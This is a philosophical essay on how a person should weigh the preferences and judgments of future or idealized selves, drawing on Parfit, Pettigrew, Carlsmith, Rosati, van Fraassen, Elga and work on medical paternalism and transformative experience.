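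The evidence is not all consistent. Urminsky and Bartels note that an earlier study by Shane Frederick found no relation between connectedness and discounting. In a later paper, from 2015, they reported that feeling connected to the future self reduced spending when people were prompted to think about what else the money could buy. FORRT's *To Know and to Care*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists a failed 2026 attempt to repeat that finding. The prompt made people less willing to buy, but how connected they felt made no difference. This counts against the 2015 result and somewhat weakens the general theory, but the attempt did not retest the study with students' gift cards.

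People's answers to such questions are also an imperfect guide to how prudently they behave. Bartels, Li and Bharti (2023) found that experts on time preference systematically overestimate how strongly people's measured patience correlates with their everyday behavior. Even people who feel disconnected from their future selves don't treat them as strangers. In a study that Urminsky and Bartels describe, participants consistently gave more money to their future selves than to other people.

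### What the experiments say about how to choose

The experiments give some evidence that people discount for roughly the reason Parfit described, but they don't show whether it is a good reason. A defender of temporal neutrality can accept every result and say that psychologists have found the cause of a common mistake. Urminsky and Bartels distinguish Parfit's claim about what is rational from their own claims about what people do.

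The graduation study also suggests that felt connectedness is a poor guide to weights. The two passages contradicted each other, and reading one for a few minutes hardly changed how much a student would really have in common with themselves a year later. If felt connectedness determined how much a future self should count, a misleading leaflet could give someone a good reason to spend their savings. Parfit's argument makes more sense if the weights depend on how connected the selves really are. People can then get the weights wrong, and the students in at least one group probably did.

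How connected people feel to a future self may not match how connected they are by Parfit's measure. Urminsky and Bartels describe research in which people thought a change disrupted their identity less if they expected it or wanted it. A shy man who hopes to become outgoing may feel that he would still be himself, or even more himself. But by Parfit's measure, losing his shyness would make his outgoing self slightly less connected to him.

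### Imprudence

Suppose a girl of fifteen takes up smoking, knowing it may give her a painful illness at sixty-five. She will share few memories and beliefs with the woman who falls ill, so Parfit's argument seems to imply that she can ignore the risk.

It doesn't go that far, because less concern is still some concern. Suppose the illness would reduce her well-being by 1,000 units, she has a one in two chance of getting it, and smoking would bring her 50 units of pleasure now. She should refuse unless her older self's well-being counts for less than a tenth as much as her own does now. If continuity also counts, the weight may never fall that low. But some imprudent choices will still be rational, especially where the harm is distant and the person will have changed a lot.

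Parfit answered that great imprudence may be morally wrong even when it isn't irrational. Dennett (1982), in *Summary of discussion*, reports Parfit's view that adding to the total amount of suffering is open to moral criticism, even if no one else is affected. If the woman of sixty-five is in some ways like another person, the girl who will become her can't defend herself by saying that she is harming only herself.

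Others in that discussion explained the wrong differently. Daniel Dennett suggested that imprudent people place burdens on society, but that explanation wouldn't cover a smoker who paid for her own care. Another proposal was that people have special duties to their future selves, like those of parents to their children. The comparison seems apt because parents also make choices that shape someone who can't yet object, and they owe that person more than they owe a stranger.

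One drawback of treating imprudence as a wrong to someone is that it may justify paternalism. We normally let adults take risks with their own health but not with other people's, so if a smoker's older self is enough like another person, outsiders may have a reason to stop her. Parfit's view also makes it harder to justify imposing sacrifices on someone now for the sake of their later self. If a child's adult self is enough like another person, parents who make him practise the violin for hours need a better justification than that he will be glad of it at thirty.

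Parfit's moral answer also protects a future self's well-being better than it protects that self's values. It gives Fernando a strong reason not to leave his retired self in pain or poverty, but much less reason to let that self decide who gets a tenth of the pension, since the charities may relieve far more suffering with the money than his children would.

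## Weight conferred by the present self's endorsement

A man who has given up gambling shares nearly all his memories, beliefs and traits with the man he would be at a poker table tonight, but he doesn't want that man deciding how much to bet. He may have much less in common with the patient old man he hopes to become, and still be glad of that man's advice. This suggests another way to set the weights, in which a different self's judgment counts because the person now accepts that self as a judge, and only as far as they accept it. *Endorsement* is this approval of another self, or of the process that produces it.

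### Present aims

The view comes from the *present-aim theory*, which Parfit set out in *Reasons and Persons* as a rival to the theory that people should do whatever is best for themselves over their whole lives. It holds that what a person has most reason to do depends on what they want now, and that what they will want later gives them no reason by itself.

Parfit used the present-aim theory to strengthen Sidgwick's challenge to the egoist. Impartial morality treats all persons and all times alike, while the present-aim theory gives special weight to both the agent and the present. The egoist gives special weight only to the agent, and so has to explain why reasons should depend on who someone is but not on when they are choosing.

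The theory comes in three versions. On the instrumental version, people should do what best fulfils their present desires as they stand. The deliberative version replaces these with the desires they would have now if they knew the relevant facts and were thinking clearly, so on this version Fred should take box B. The critical version adds that some desires are irrational and that people may be irrational for lacking others. Only the critical version gives grounds for criticizing a girl who smokes because she doesn't care about being ill at sixty-five, and who still wouldn't care after thinking it over. But those grounds don't come from anything she cares about.

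Someone who accepts the present-aim theory can still give future selves weight, because people often want their later selves to have what they will want by then. If Aneri wants her working life to suit whoever ends up living it, she can give the later officer a share of the decision. The arithmetic is the same as before, but the justification is different. Pettigrew thinks the officer is owed some weight because the decision affects her. On the endorsement view, she gets only what Aneri is now willing to give her, which may be nothing. Aneri can also trust the officer about what night shifts are like but not about how much freedom people should have at work.

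Present aims change, however, sometimes within minutes. In *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew describes wanting to spend five minutes on social media at one o'clock. His second choice is not to log on, and his last is to stay for half an hour. He knows that once he logs on he will want the half hour. If he does what he most prefers at each moment, he logs on and stays, and gets the outcome he ranks last both before and after.

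Even if the man at one o'clock doesn't accept the man at five past as a judge of how long to stay, the man at five past may accept himself. Pettigrew asks when a person must endorse their preferences for them to count as autonomous. If they must do so while they have them, an addict's cravings may qualify. If they must do so beforehand, a new father's devotion to his child may not, since he didn't approve of such priorities before he adopted. The present-aim theorist answers "now", but five minutes later that answer gives authority to a different self.

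### Accepting the conditions rather than the self

People can't easily inspect an idealized self, because they lack the knowledge that makes it ideal, but they can have a view about the conditions that produce it. Rosati based a requirement on this in "Internalism and the Good for a Person" (1996). *Internalism* here is roughly the claim that nothing can be good in itself for a person unless they are capable of caring about it.

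According to Rosati's version, *two-tier internalism*, something is good for a person only if she would want it for her actual self under certain improved conditions. She must also already care about what she would want under those conditions, at least when she is in an ordinary fit state to judge, for example awake and sober, and not delusional, severely depressed or overcome by emotion.

The tactless friend's informed self has acquired empathy and wants him to be kinder. The friend may care nothing for tact, but he may also think, when calm, that someone who knew how his remarks feel would be a better judge of how to treat his friends. If so, his informed self's wish carries some weight with him. If he would dismiss anything that such a soft-hearted version of himself wanted, the wish fails Rosati's test. The chocolate-obsessed self fails it too, because someone who hates chocolate has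 no reason to think that an obsession with it improves a person's choice of pudding.

But people accept different conditions, and some accept bad ones. Suppose a woman trusts only what she decides after prayer and fasting, and in that state she would refuse an operation that would give her twenty healthy years. Either the operation isn't good for her, which is hard to believe, or something can be good for her without passing the test. Sarch (2010) goes further in *Internalism about a person's good*, arguing that no substantive theory of well-being is consistent with two-tier internalism. He agrees with Rosati that hers is the best formulation of the internalist idea, but rejects all five of her arguments for internalism.

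Even if Sarch is right, something like Rosati's second condition could still hold as a claim about authority. The operation might be good for the woman even though no self she trusts would recommend it, and a self she doesn't trust might still have no standing to decide for her.

Yudkowsky includes a similar condition in CEV, which would have an AI follow our wishes "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated". He says the extrapolation should use only the desires and traits Fred would want it to use. The AI would check whether Fred wants a desire included before working out what the extrapolated Fred wants. For instance, since Fred hopes to outgrow his hatred of Steve, the AI can leave the hatred out on Fred's authority rather than its programmers'.

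The condition also excludes absurd methods. Someone could claim to extrapolate Fred by imagining a potted plant in his place and decoding the movement of its leaves. Yudkowsky thinks Fred would object, and adds that he didn't reach this view just by imagining how the leaves would move. The objection has to come from Fred, because consulting the plant about the method would already be using the method. But Yudkowsky's phrase "would want" leaves it unclear whether the actual Fred or an extrapolated one has to approve.

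### Carlsmith's dilemma

In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith argues that trouble follows whether or not the actual person's attitudes determine which process of idealization counts. If they do, the trouble is that people are often as divided about how to reflect as about what to do. Someone may trust their cool judgment on Monday and their passions on Tuesday. Telling them to resolve this by the best method of reflection is like telling a group that can't agree on a voting rule to vote on it using the best rule. Carlsmith doubts that everyone already has an implicit method that only needs to be carried out, because the method a person would choose may depend on the weather, their breakfast or the order in which they read certain books.

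This answer also gives some attitudes an unexplained priority over others. In one of Carlsmith's examples, Harriet has a sadistic desire for a colleague to fail and suffer, and wishes she didn't have it. Idealizers usually give priority to the wish, but it isn't obvious why a desire about another desire should take precedence. Pettigrew raises the same doubt, and adds that such *higher-order preferences* tend to change together with the preferences they are about. He now prefers having the priorities of a childless man, but if he adopted a child he would prefer having a father's, so his present and future selves would also disagree about which priorities to have.

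Perhaps Harriet's wish should win because it fits better with the rest of what she cares about, such as fairness and self-respect. This reason is sensible, but it doesn't depend on the wish being about a desire. If Harriet enjoyed cruelty in most of her dealings and had only one faint wish to be nicer, her desire to be cruel should win by the same reasoning.

Another problem is that attitudes which fix the process can't be mistaken. A person might agree to watch a pattern of pixels that would scramble her values, or choose a method of reflection that locks in her beliefs before she has learned much. We want to say that she has chosen badly. Ordinary reflection allows for this kind of mistake. Someone who discovers that her favourite method would make her give up a value she cherishes can treat that as a reason to doubt the method.

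To say that she wouldn't choose the pixels if she were better informed and more thoughtful is to use her idealized attitudes to choose the process of idealization, and we still need to know which process produced those attitudes. We could escape this circle by accepting any process that the resulting self approves of, but Carlsmith objects that "self-ratification is too cheap." He imagines a novel that regularly turns altruists into egoists without containing any falsehoods or logical errors. An altruist who hears about it may regard it as a kind of brainwashing, but after reading it she would think it had shown her a better way to live. Each self approves of its own outlook, so their approval gives us no way to choose between them.

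Self-approval might still be useful for ruling processes out, because it counts against a process if the selves it produces disown it. For example, someone who makes a plan for his life after three nights without sleep may later say that he was in no state to make it. But a process can be terrible even if the selves it produces approve of it.

Combining actual and idealized attitudes doesn't obviously help. Carlsmith imagines ten copies of himself thinking for a thousand years, with another ten copies checking each step for a thousand years. He wonders why it shouldn't be a hundred copies, or a billion years, and finds no natural place to stop. This is a problem only for someone who wants the result to define what is valuable, because someone who just wants better advice than their own can stop whenever the advice is good enough.

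### Choosing whom to listen to

Carlsmith concludes that no hypothetical self has authority over a person until the person grants it. A friend of his was upset by the thought that the friend's own idealized self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith thinks the friend is free to reject that self, even if every process the friend considers ideal would lead to it. That outcome would be one more fact about the friend, and he would still have to decide how to respond to it.

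People can also give this authority in degrees. Carlsmith sometimes consults an imaginary ghost of himself that can go anywhere in space and time and replay history with changes. It has endless patience, but it is alone, can't alter its own mind and can't understand anything that he couldn't. He trusts it more because it is so ordinary. If it made copies of itself and they built a civilization, he would defer to them at first, but less as they became stranger. This resembles Yudkowsky's discount for distance, but the weight falls because Carlsmith's own trust falls. A more adventurous person could keep deferring for much longer.

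One might object that this means the chooser can't be wrong, which was also a reason not to rely on actual attitudes. Carlsmith partly accepts this. He thinks some choices create a standard instead of conforming to one, and that such choices are in a sense infallible. He admits he can't fully explain why they aren't arbitrary, but says they differ from picking between two equally good options because the chooser isn't indifferent.

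That difference is real but limited. A woman who is infatuated with a guru wants to become the disciple he describes. Her friends may well change her mind by reminding her that she loves her children and has always distrusted flatterers. But if she has no such concerns, the endorsement view gives her friends no grounds for saying that she has chosen the wrong judge. Carlsmith points out that any subjectivist has to stop somewhere, but someone who gives the informed self full authority would stop at the facts about the guru, not at her feelings about him.

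### Approving the next step and approving the last

*Direct endorsement* is the present self's approval of the final self, or of the whole process leading to it. In *stepwise endorsement*, each self approves only the next one. Stepwise endorsement doesn't guarantee direct endorsement, since a person may trust who they will be in a year, and that self may trust its own successor, even though the person today would reject that successor.

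The best-known illustration comes from Scott Alexander's *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012), which *Slippery Slopes and the Alien Explanation* (2024) summarizes. Someone offers Gandhi $1 million to take a pill that will make him 1% less reluctant to murder. He would still be very much a pacifist and could give the money to charity, so he accepts. He then keeps getting the same offer. After sober thought, the original Gandhi might settle on five pills and $5 million, but a Gandhi with 95% of the original reluctance decides whether to take the sixth, and he is a little less troubled by the prospect of losing more.

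Suppose each pill removes one hundredth of Gandhi's original reluctance to murder, and each Gandhi is comfortable with a self who has taken five more pills than he has. Twenty successive approvals then leave him with $100 million and no reluctance, an outcome the original Gandhi would have refused at any price. Direct endorsement by the original Gandhi would permit only five pills, while stepwise endorsement permits all hundred.

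If Gandhi foresees this, he has reason to refuse even the first pill. Pettigrew calls taking account of how one will choose later "sophisticated choice", and it would similarly keep him off social media altogether. Alexander suggests that Gandhi could instead put up a fence at five pills, for example by giving his most valued possessions to a friend who will destroy them if Gandhi takes a sixth. Pettigrew could likewise install an app that logs him out after five minutes. If the fence holds, the earlier self gets the result he wanted.

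Gandhi's case makes direct endorsement look clearly better, but requiring it would also block a great deal of education. The hunter-gatherer Fred might be appalled by a Fred who had studied for years and given up most of his people's beliefs. Yet he and each later Fred might gladly agree to the next lesson. Similarly, a man whose parents taught him that women shouldn't vote may change his mind one argument at a time, until he supports an equality that would once have outraged him. His earlier outrage seems a poor reason to have stopped listening to the arguments.

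Reducing trust at each step of the chain doesn't distinguish the two cases. If each self passes on 95% of its authority, a self twenty steps away has about 36%, whether it is a murderer or a graduate. The cases differ in what causes each step. Gandhi takes the pills for the money, and they weaken a concern without giving him any reason to care less. The man who becomes a graduate hears arguments that he can examine and reject.

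A defensible account therefore seems to need the present self to directly endorse a kind of change rather than a particular outcome. Fred can decide now to accept whatever he comes to think by learning facts and testing arguments, and to disregard whatever he comes to think because of drugs or bribes. This lets him reach views he can't foresee. Small steps are still useful, since they give him a chance to notice that something has gone wrong, but they can't replace the original endorsement, because the self who notices may already have changed.

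The commenter on *On the limits of idealized values* who recommends small steps warns that these steps soon stop helping, because once people have fixed the obvious problems, they still face hard questions about which further changes are best. Even simple steps can favour some of a person's conflicting desires over others.

The altruist with the novel is a harder case, because she normally accepts being changed by reading and objects only to where this book would lead her. If she can withdraw her approval whenever she dislikes a result, she will never learn anything unwelcome, but if she can never withdraw it, a general trust in books could make her lose the concern for others that she values most. She could reasonably treat the forecast as a reason to look harder at how the book persuades people. She never meant to accept being worn down, so her approval doesn't cover a book that works that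 way. If the book persuades by argument, she can consider the argument apart from the prose.

### Deciding for someone else

Endorsement matters more when one person acts for another, because anyone who wants to overrule someone can claim to be serving that person's better self. *Paternalism* is interference with a person's liberty or decisions for their own good, against their will or their present values. Ben-Moshe (2023), in *Internal and External Paternalism*, separates cases by the standard the interfering person relies on. A doctor relies on a standard outside the patient's values when he or she gives blood to a Jehovah's Witness against the patient's wishes because society thinks such religious beliefs are mistaken.

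Ben-Moshe contrasts this with Mr. R., a married father of three who is paralysed from the neck down after a riding accident and will need a ventilator for the rest of his life. A few days later, still able to decide for himself, he asks the doctors to disconnect it. Two years earlier he had told his wife that he would never prefer death to life, whatever his physical condition. An intern thinks the doctors should refuse because the trauma has cut him off from his long-held values. She could also appeal to what an ideal Mr. R. would want, one who could imagine his future more fully or whose wishes were more consistent. For example, the actual Mr. R. might say that he wants to die at once and also that nothing matters more to him than seeing his son get married next year.

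A patient may resent unwanted treatment just as much when the doctors say that his ideal self wants it. Ben-Moshe answers that the interference is easier to justify if the patient could come to recognize that self's authority by deliberating from his current values, and not just through a blow on the head or a sudden conversion. Otherwise, his ideal self's values are foreign to him in much the way that society's values would be.

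This limits what the doctors may do. They are relying on Mr. R.'s ability to deliberate, so they should not damage it. Refusing to disconnect the ventilator is therefore easier to defend than, say, deceiving him about his prognosis. They should keep explaining to people who can hold them to account why they think he could change his mind. If he talks the matter over for a long time and still prefers to die, Ben-Moshe thinks they should accept that this may be what he really values.

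Ben-Moshe also gives weight to the ideal self's approval of deferring to itself. Carlsmith's argument about self-approval suggests that this adds little, because almost any self would do the same. How the ideal self is derived from the patient's actual values matters more. But even if Mr. R. could accept such a judge, he has not accepted one. A determined doctor can always say that Mr. R. needs another month. The doctor might also lead him through small concessions to a view he would now reject, so that he endorses each step under pressure. Ben-Moshe acknowledges the danger that doctors will project their own values onto patients, and leaves open whether the risks of allowing this kind of paternalism outweigh its benefits.

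Mr. R. has already heard the facts, which makes his case much harder than Mill's example of an unsafe bridge. Mill thought it permissible to seize a man who is about to step onto the bridge, if there is no time to warn him, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. We can be almost certain that the man would agree as soon as he heard the facts.

Yudkowsky proposes a stricter rule for dealings between humans. If Fred says he has heard the argument and still disagrees, his answer is final, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests. Yudkowsky mentions exceptions for cases like that of parents and children. Applied to Mr. R., the rule might require the doctors to disconnect the ventilator within days, whereas Ben-Moshe would have them wait.

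Waiting seems right, because death is irreversible and Mr. R. has had only a few days to take in what has happened to him. But it burdens him, because he must spend the time on a ventilator he has asked them to remove. The chance that he will come to endorse their refusal can justify a delay, but it doesn't justify overruling him indefinitely. His gratitude a year later wouldn't show that they had been right to go on, because the year might have changed what he values.

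## Whether a later judgment is evidence or makes something good

If Mr. R. stayed on the ventilator for a year and was then glad to be alive, his gladness could have evidential weight, as a sign that his life held more for him than he could see a few days after the accident. It could also have constitutive weight, as part of what made the year good. The evidential weight should depend on how reliable his gladness is as a sign, but the constitutive weight doesn't. A year's experience would add to the evidential weight, and a drug that made him cheerful about everything would remove it.

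A later self's judgments can be evidence that some things are good and can help make other things good. Suppose a woman emigrates to Norway, and ten years later she thinks the schools are good and loves the long winters. Her opinion of the schools is evidence of their quality, because they would be just as good if she thought otherwise. But if she stopped loving the winters, they would probably stop being good for her. Anyone who weighs her later judgments against her present ones first has to work out which judgments are evidence and which help make something good.

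### When to trust a later belief

Philosophers have worked out the theory of deference mainly for beliefs, which at least have a clear target. In "Belief and the Will" (1984), Bas van Fraassen proposed the *reflection principle*:

P₁(A | P₂(A) = r) = r

Here P₁ is a person's confidence now, P₂ is their confidence at some later time, and the bar means "supposing that". In Pettigrew's examples, someone who is certain that tomorrow they will be 70% confident of rain on Saturday should be 70% confident today. If they think they are equally likely to be 60% or 70% confident tomorrow, they should be 65% confident today. The rationale is that the later self will know everything the present self knows, and more.

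But later selves sometimes know less or think worse. Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, sorts the counterexamples into six types. David Christensen imagined a drug, LSQ, that makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. Someone about to take it has no reason to believe this now. William Talbott's example is a man eating spaghetti who knows that he will forget tonight's dinner and remember only that he has spaghetti one night in ten. His later self will be 10% confident that he ate spaghetti tonight, even though the man can see it on his plate now.

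Briggs adds the example of an agnostic who is considering a PhD at a university where all the professors think that people can choose what to believe. The agnostic expects that studying there would make her believe in God. Whether she should take this as evidence that God exists depends on whether the university would teach her to notice evidence she has been missing or just lower her standards.

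Van Fraassen (1995) observed that most of his critics' examples resembled the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that the Sirens' song would disturb his mind. Van Fraassen had originally defended the principle by arguing that people who violate it will accept bets that together lose money whatever happens. Suppose a man who is certain to take LSQ tomorrow is 1% confident today that he can fly. Today he would sell, for $1, a ticket that pays $100 if he can fly, and tomorrow he would buy it back for $99. He loses $98 whether or not he can fly. Briggs accepts that such people are open to a sure loss but denies that their beliefs are incoherent. The man correctly suspects that his beliefs tomorrow won't fit with those he has today, and Briggs calls this suspicion self-doubt.

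On Briggs's account, people should defer completely to their later self only if they are certain that it will have accurate evidence and respond to it properly. Otherwise they should subtract the error they expect. Briggs illustrates this with Patrick Maher's example of Persi, a magician so eloquent that his listener will become certain of whatever he says about a coin toss. The listener is now 90% sure that Persi knows how the coin landed. If Persi says heads, there is a 90% chance that he knows, and a further 5% chance that he is guessing and happens to be right. So the listener should treat their future certainty as grounds for 95% confidence.

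Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, says we can defer to someone's information, their judgment, or both. If we defer to both, we treat them as an *expert* and adopt their opinion. If we trust their judgment but know something they don't, we should treat them as a *guru* and adopt the opinion they would have if they knew it. In Elga's example, a man has been seeding the clouds, and a forecaster who doesn't know this puts the chance of rain at 5%. He should believe what she would say if someone told her about the seeding. The man with the spaghetti can treat his forgetful later self in the same way, since that self would agree about the dinner if he still had tonight's evidence. Spohn (2023) instead handles forgetting with a separate, backward-looking principle, and argues that it isn't a special case of deferring to experts.

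Elga thinks complete deference is rarely reasonable, even to a guru. He would believe his forecaster if she were confident of snow, but if she were confident that it would rain aubergines, he would conclude that she was crazy. He would react the same way if he learned that he himself was going to believe it would rain aubergines.

### What a change of mind is worth

Suppose the woman has not yet emigrated and is 60% confident that the move would be good for her. She then learns that a later self, after some time in Norway, would call it bad. This later self relies on evidence independent of her current evidence and judges such moves correctly 80% of the time, whether they are good or bad.

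We can work out how confident she should be by imagining 100 women in her position. The move would be good for 60 of them and bad for 40. Their later selves would wrongly call it bad in 12 of the 60 good cases and rightly call it bad in 32 of the 40 bad ones. So 12 of the 44 negative verdicts are mistaken, and her confidence that the move is good should fall to about 27%.

She has to learn what the verdict would be, not just that there will be one. She now sees a 44% chance of a negative verdict, which would lower her confidence to 27%, and a 56% chance of a positive one, which would raise it to 48/56, or about 86%. Weighted by their chances, these average to the 60% she started with.

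The figure of 86% is higher than both her own 60% and the later self's 80%, so it can't be a weighted average of the two. Pettigrew uses an example from Michael Titelbaum and Matthew Kopec to make a similar point. Ten people judge a series of claims. Each time, nine give the right answer and one, who is equally likely to be any of them, gives the wrong one, so each person is right 90% of the time. If two people picked at random agree, both must be right, and they can be certain of their answer. If they disagree, each should drop to 50% confidence. So if later judgments are evidence, averaging is the wrong way to combine them. Counting selves is also misleading in that case, because eight later selves who all learned from the same experience provide little more evidence than one of them. But if their judgments help to make things good, each of the eight may deserve weight of its own.

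The woman should change her mind less if her later self has merely adapted. Suppose she stays at home, and 80% of people who stay come to think that leaving would have been a mistake, whether or not it would have been. Her later self would then judge the move bad in 48 of the 60 cases where it would be good and 32 of the 40 where it would be bad. Since 48 of those 80 negative verdicts come from cases where the move would be good, her confidence in it should stay at 60%. Suppose instead that half of the later selves have adapted so thoroughly that they always call the move bad, and the other half judge as well as before. There would be 36 negative verdicts in the good cases and 36 in the bad ones, so her confidence should fall to 50%.

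Losing information has a different effect. Suppose the woman would be 50% confident that the move is good if she hadn't learned some encouraging facts about Norwegian employers, and her later self has forgotten those facts. On her own evidence, the later self would be 20% confident. If the woman treated her later self as an expert, she would adopt the 20%. If she treats her later self as a guru, she adds the forgotten facts back in and arrives at 27% again. A later self who had forgotten those facts and learned nothing new would be at 50%, and the woman should then stay at 60%.

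### Whether desires work the same way

Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, proposes a similar principle for desires, *Desire Reflection*, which requires a person to want something now as much as they expect, on average, to want it later. The principle allows tastes to change. A man who likes bananas today but will like oranges tomorrow can satisfy it by already wanting an orange for tomorrow's lunch. He violates it if he wants a banana for that lunch and knows that tomorrow morning he will want an orange instead.

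Arntzenius supports the principle by pointing out that people who violate it can be made to pay twice, like Aneri during her police training. He admits that someone who foresaw this could refuse to make the first payment, but he still finds such foreseeable switches worrying. The same complaint applies to Fernando's expected change of mind about his pension.

Arntzenius needs only *Weak Desire Reflection*, which forbids such mismatches when they come merely from learning something. He imagines a friend who shares all your beliefs and values and then learns something he can't tell you. If the friend advises you how to act, surely you should follow the advice. A future self who differs from you only in knowing more is in the friend's position. The comparison fits Fred and the boxes very well, but not Fernando, who may learn nothing between now and retirement that bears on the choice.

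Even the weak principle may be too strong. The blog post *Desire Reflection*, a reply to Arntzenius, describes Mary, who can pay $1 for a lottery ticket with a 50% chance of winning $1,000. Because of an administrative error, she also has a 1 in 10,000 chance of winning without a ticket. She buys one. Later she forgets whether she bought it, and then hears whether she has won. If she has won, she will hope she didn't pay for a ticket, and if she has lost, she will hope she didn't waste the dollar. She can therefore be certain in advance that she will wish she hadn't bought a ticket, but she is still right to buy it.

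The post defends a conditional principle that is closer to van Fraassen's, and Mary satisfies it. She will later place a value of $1,000 on not having bought a ticket only if she has won, and winning without having paid is worth $1,000 to her now. Her later wish responds to news about the prize, so she has to ask what news would produce it before she can use it to judge the purchase.

### If values were beliefs about what is good

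Deference could extend much further if wanting something meant believing it to be good. Pettigrew examines a view of this kind, on which everything has one correct value, and the value a person puts on an option is their best estimate of it. His example is Effie, who is twenty and may join the army. She thinks it equally likely that a soldier's life is worth 9 or 1, so she values it at 5, the same as civilian life. By thirty she will be 90% confident of one figure or the other, and will value soldiering at either 8.2 or 1.8. She can't tell which it will be, so the average value she expects to put on it is still 5, and there is no conflict between her present and later selves to resolve.

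Fernando does know which way he will go. On this view, he must either adopt his later opinion now or regard the change as a lapse, like the effect of a drug. Pettigrew thinks most people would regard it as a lapse, in which case Fernando should sign. Fernando's partner Franklin is harder to advise. He prefers giving to health charities, expects to prefer educational ones by retirement, and thinks both preferences are reasonable and so is the way he will move from one to the other. Pettigrew compares him to someone who disagrees with an equally rational person about the same evidence. Franklin might keep his current view, give it up or compromise, depending on what he thinks his later opinion indicates about the truth.

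Pettigrew rejects this view because it requires too many facts about value, such as whether playing in a band is better than studying particle physics, and exactly how much better. The philosopher David Lewis raised a more formal objection, which many people think shows that standard decision theory cannot treat desires as beliefs about goodness. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015) argues that Lewis relied on an assumption that conflicts with the decision theory he was using. However, it also refutes every version of the idea that allows only two levels of goodness.

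One can accept part of the view. Pettigrew agrees that the destruction of the world is objectively worse than a scratched finger. If someone expects to stop believing this, they can treat their later self as mistaken without seeming unfair to it. But if they expect to give up music for physics, it is much less clear that either self is wrong. The later self then seems to matter more as someone whose interests are at stake than as a source of evidence about what is good.

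### How well people foresee their later views

All the figures for the move to Norway depend on the woman knowing what her later self would say. Research suggests that people often get such forecasts wrong. In *The End of History Illusion* (2013), Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson studied more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. Some reported how much their personality, values or preferences had changed over the past ten years, and others predicted how much these would change over the next ten. At every age, people predicted less change than people ten years older remembered. Participants also offered an average of about $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years, but only about $80 to see a band now that had been their favourite ten years earlier.

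People may exaggerate how much they used to differ, which would produce the same gap even if their forecasts were accurate. The researchers checked this for personality with a survey that measured the same Americans twice, about ten years apart, and found that remembered change was close to measured change. This result is less reassuring about values, which matter more here.

*Projection bias* is the tendency to overestimate how much one's future tastes will resemble one's present ones. Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen (1998) asked office workers in Amsterdam to choose a snack to receive a week later. Some would receive it just after lunch, when they could expect to be full. In this group, 42% of those who chose while hungry picked an unhealthy snack, compared with 26% of those who chose while full.

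The economists George Loewenstein, Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin (2003) modelled this bias by treating a forecast as a mixture of the true later value and the present one. If Aneri's forecast were an even mixture, she would expect her later self to value police work at 10, halfway between her present value of 2 and the true later value of 18. The officer's judgment would then need more than half of the weight, rather than more than a quarter, for police work to rank first.

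People also misjudge how strongly events will affect them. In a 1998 study by Gilbert and colleagues, assistant professors predicted how happy they would be in the years after getting or being refused tenure. On a seven-point scale, they expected about 5.9 if they got it and 3.4 if they didn't. People whose tenure had already been decided reported about 5.2 and 4.7. Linda Levine and colleagues argued in 2012 that the wording of such questions inflates the error. People asked how happy they will be after an event may describe how they will feel about the event, while people asked afterwards describe their mood in general. When both questions asked about the same kind of feeling, forecasts were more accurate. Wilson and Gilbert replied that the bias also appears in studies without this problem.

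An unreliable forecast of a later self's judgment should carry less weight, even if the later self is an excellent judge. Suppose the woman has only a 70% chance of correctly predicting her later self's verdict on Norway, whether that verdict is good or bad. If she predicts that her later self would call the move bad, her confidence should then fall from 60% to about 48%, not to 27%. If her predictions were no better than coin tosses, it should stay at 60%.

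This doubt also matters if the later self's judgment helps make the life good, but the aggregate utility view already accounts for it through the probability that Aneri's values will change. If Aneri also gave the officer's judgment less weight because she wasn't sure what the officer would want, she would count the same doubt twice.

### How the rival weights fare on each reading

Giving full authority to the best-informed self makes most sense if there is something for that self to be right about. Even then, the person can only guess what that self would say, and may know too little about it to rely on the guess. If judgments help to make things good, being better informed no longer obviously gives a self more authority. The woman who actually spends the winters in Norway seems to have a better claim to make them good by loving them than a fully informed self who will never exist.

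Giving less weight to the judgments of more idealized selves is also easier to defend if those judgments are evidence of what is good, because each further step of extrapolation makes them harder to predict. If the judgments make things good, defending the lower weight requires the more doubtful claim that distance from the present self matters in itself.

Giving equal weight to every time of life is easier to defend if a person's wants make things good for them, since it is then natural to ask why one time should count for more than another. Equal weights don't work as a measure of reliability, because a boy of ten is not as good a judge of pensions as the man he becomes at fifty.

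Connectedness is no better as a measure of reliability, and may even be inversely related to it. A self who shares nearly all of someone's memories and beliefs mostly repeats evidence they already have, so its agreement tells them little. A less connected self who has lived abroad, changed jobs or brought up children may have more to teach them. Parfit's argument was about concern, though, and a person can care less about what a distant self wants while still taking seriously what that self has learned.

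When a person endorses a future self's judgment, she may be estimating which of her selves judges well, and that estimate can be wrong. A woman who trusts only what she decides after prayer and fasting may think more clearly when she has eaten. If her trust instead determines which self's wants count, she can perhaps give her fasting self the final say on whether twenty more years are worth having, but her trust doesn't affect whether an operation would give her those years.

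## What follows when the choice creates the judge

The woman who may move to Norway has two possible later selves, one who went and one who stayed, and her decision determines which one will exist. If each would approve of the choice that produced her, the woman can't decide by asking what she will think later, because the answer depends on what she does now. Aneri faces the same difficulty in deciding whether to join the police, as does anyone deciding whether to have a child.

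### Big decisions and transformative experiences

The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit wrote about such choices in her 2006 paper "Big Decisions". Pettigrew (2023), in *Nudging for changing selves*, describes big decisions as ones that lead to what L. A. Paul calls personally transformative experiences. By Paul's definitions, quoted in Friedman's *Epistemically Transformative Experience* (2015), an experience is *epistemically transformative* if it teaches someone something they could not have learned without having it, and *personally transformative* if it changes their point of view so much that it revises their core preferences or how they experience being themselves. Tasting an unfamiliar fruit might be only epistemically transformative, while falling in love for the first time, an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, tends to be both.

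Parenthood is the usual example. On Paul's view, a childless person can't know beforehand what it will be like to love their own child, and that love may change how much they value everything else. This goes further than saying that people forecast badly. Better information could correct the forecasts of the office workers who chose their snacks while hungry, but if Paul is right, a future parent can learn some of what they need to know only by becoming a parent. Sebo and Paul (2021), in *Effective Altruism and Transformative Experience*, conclude that such choices limit our ability to make informed, rational and authentic plans.

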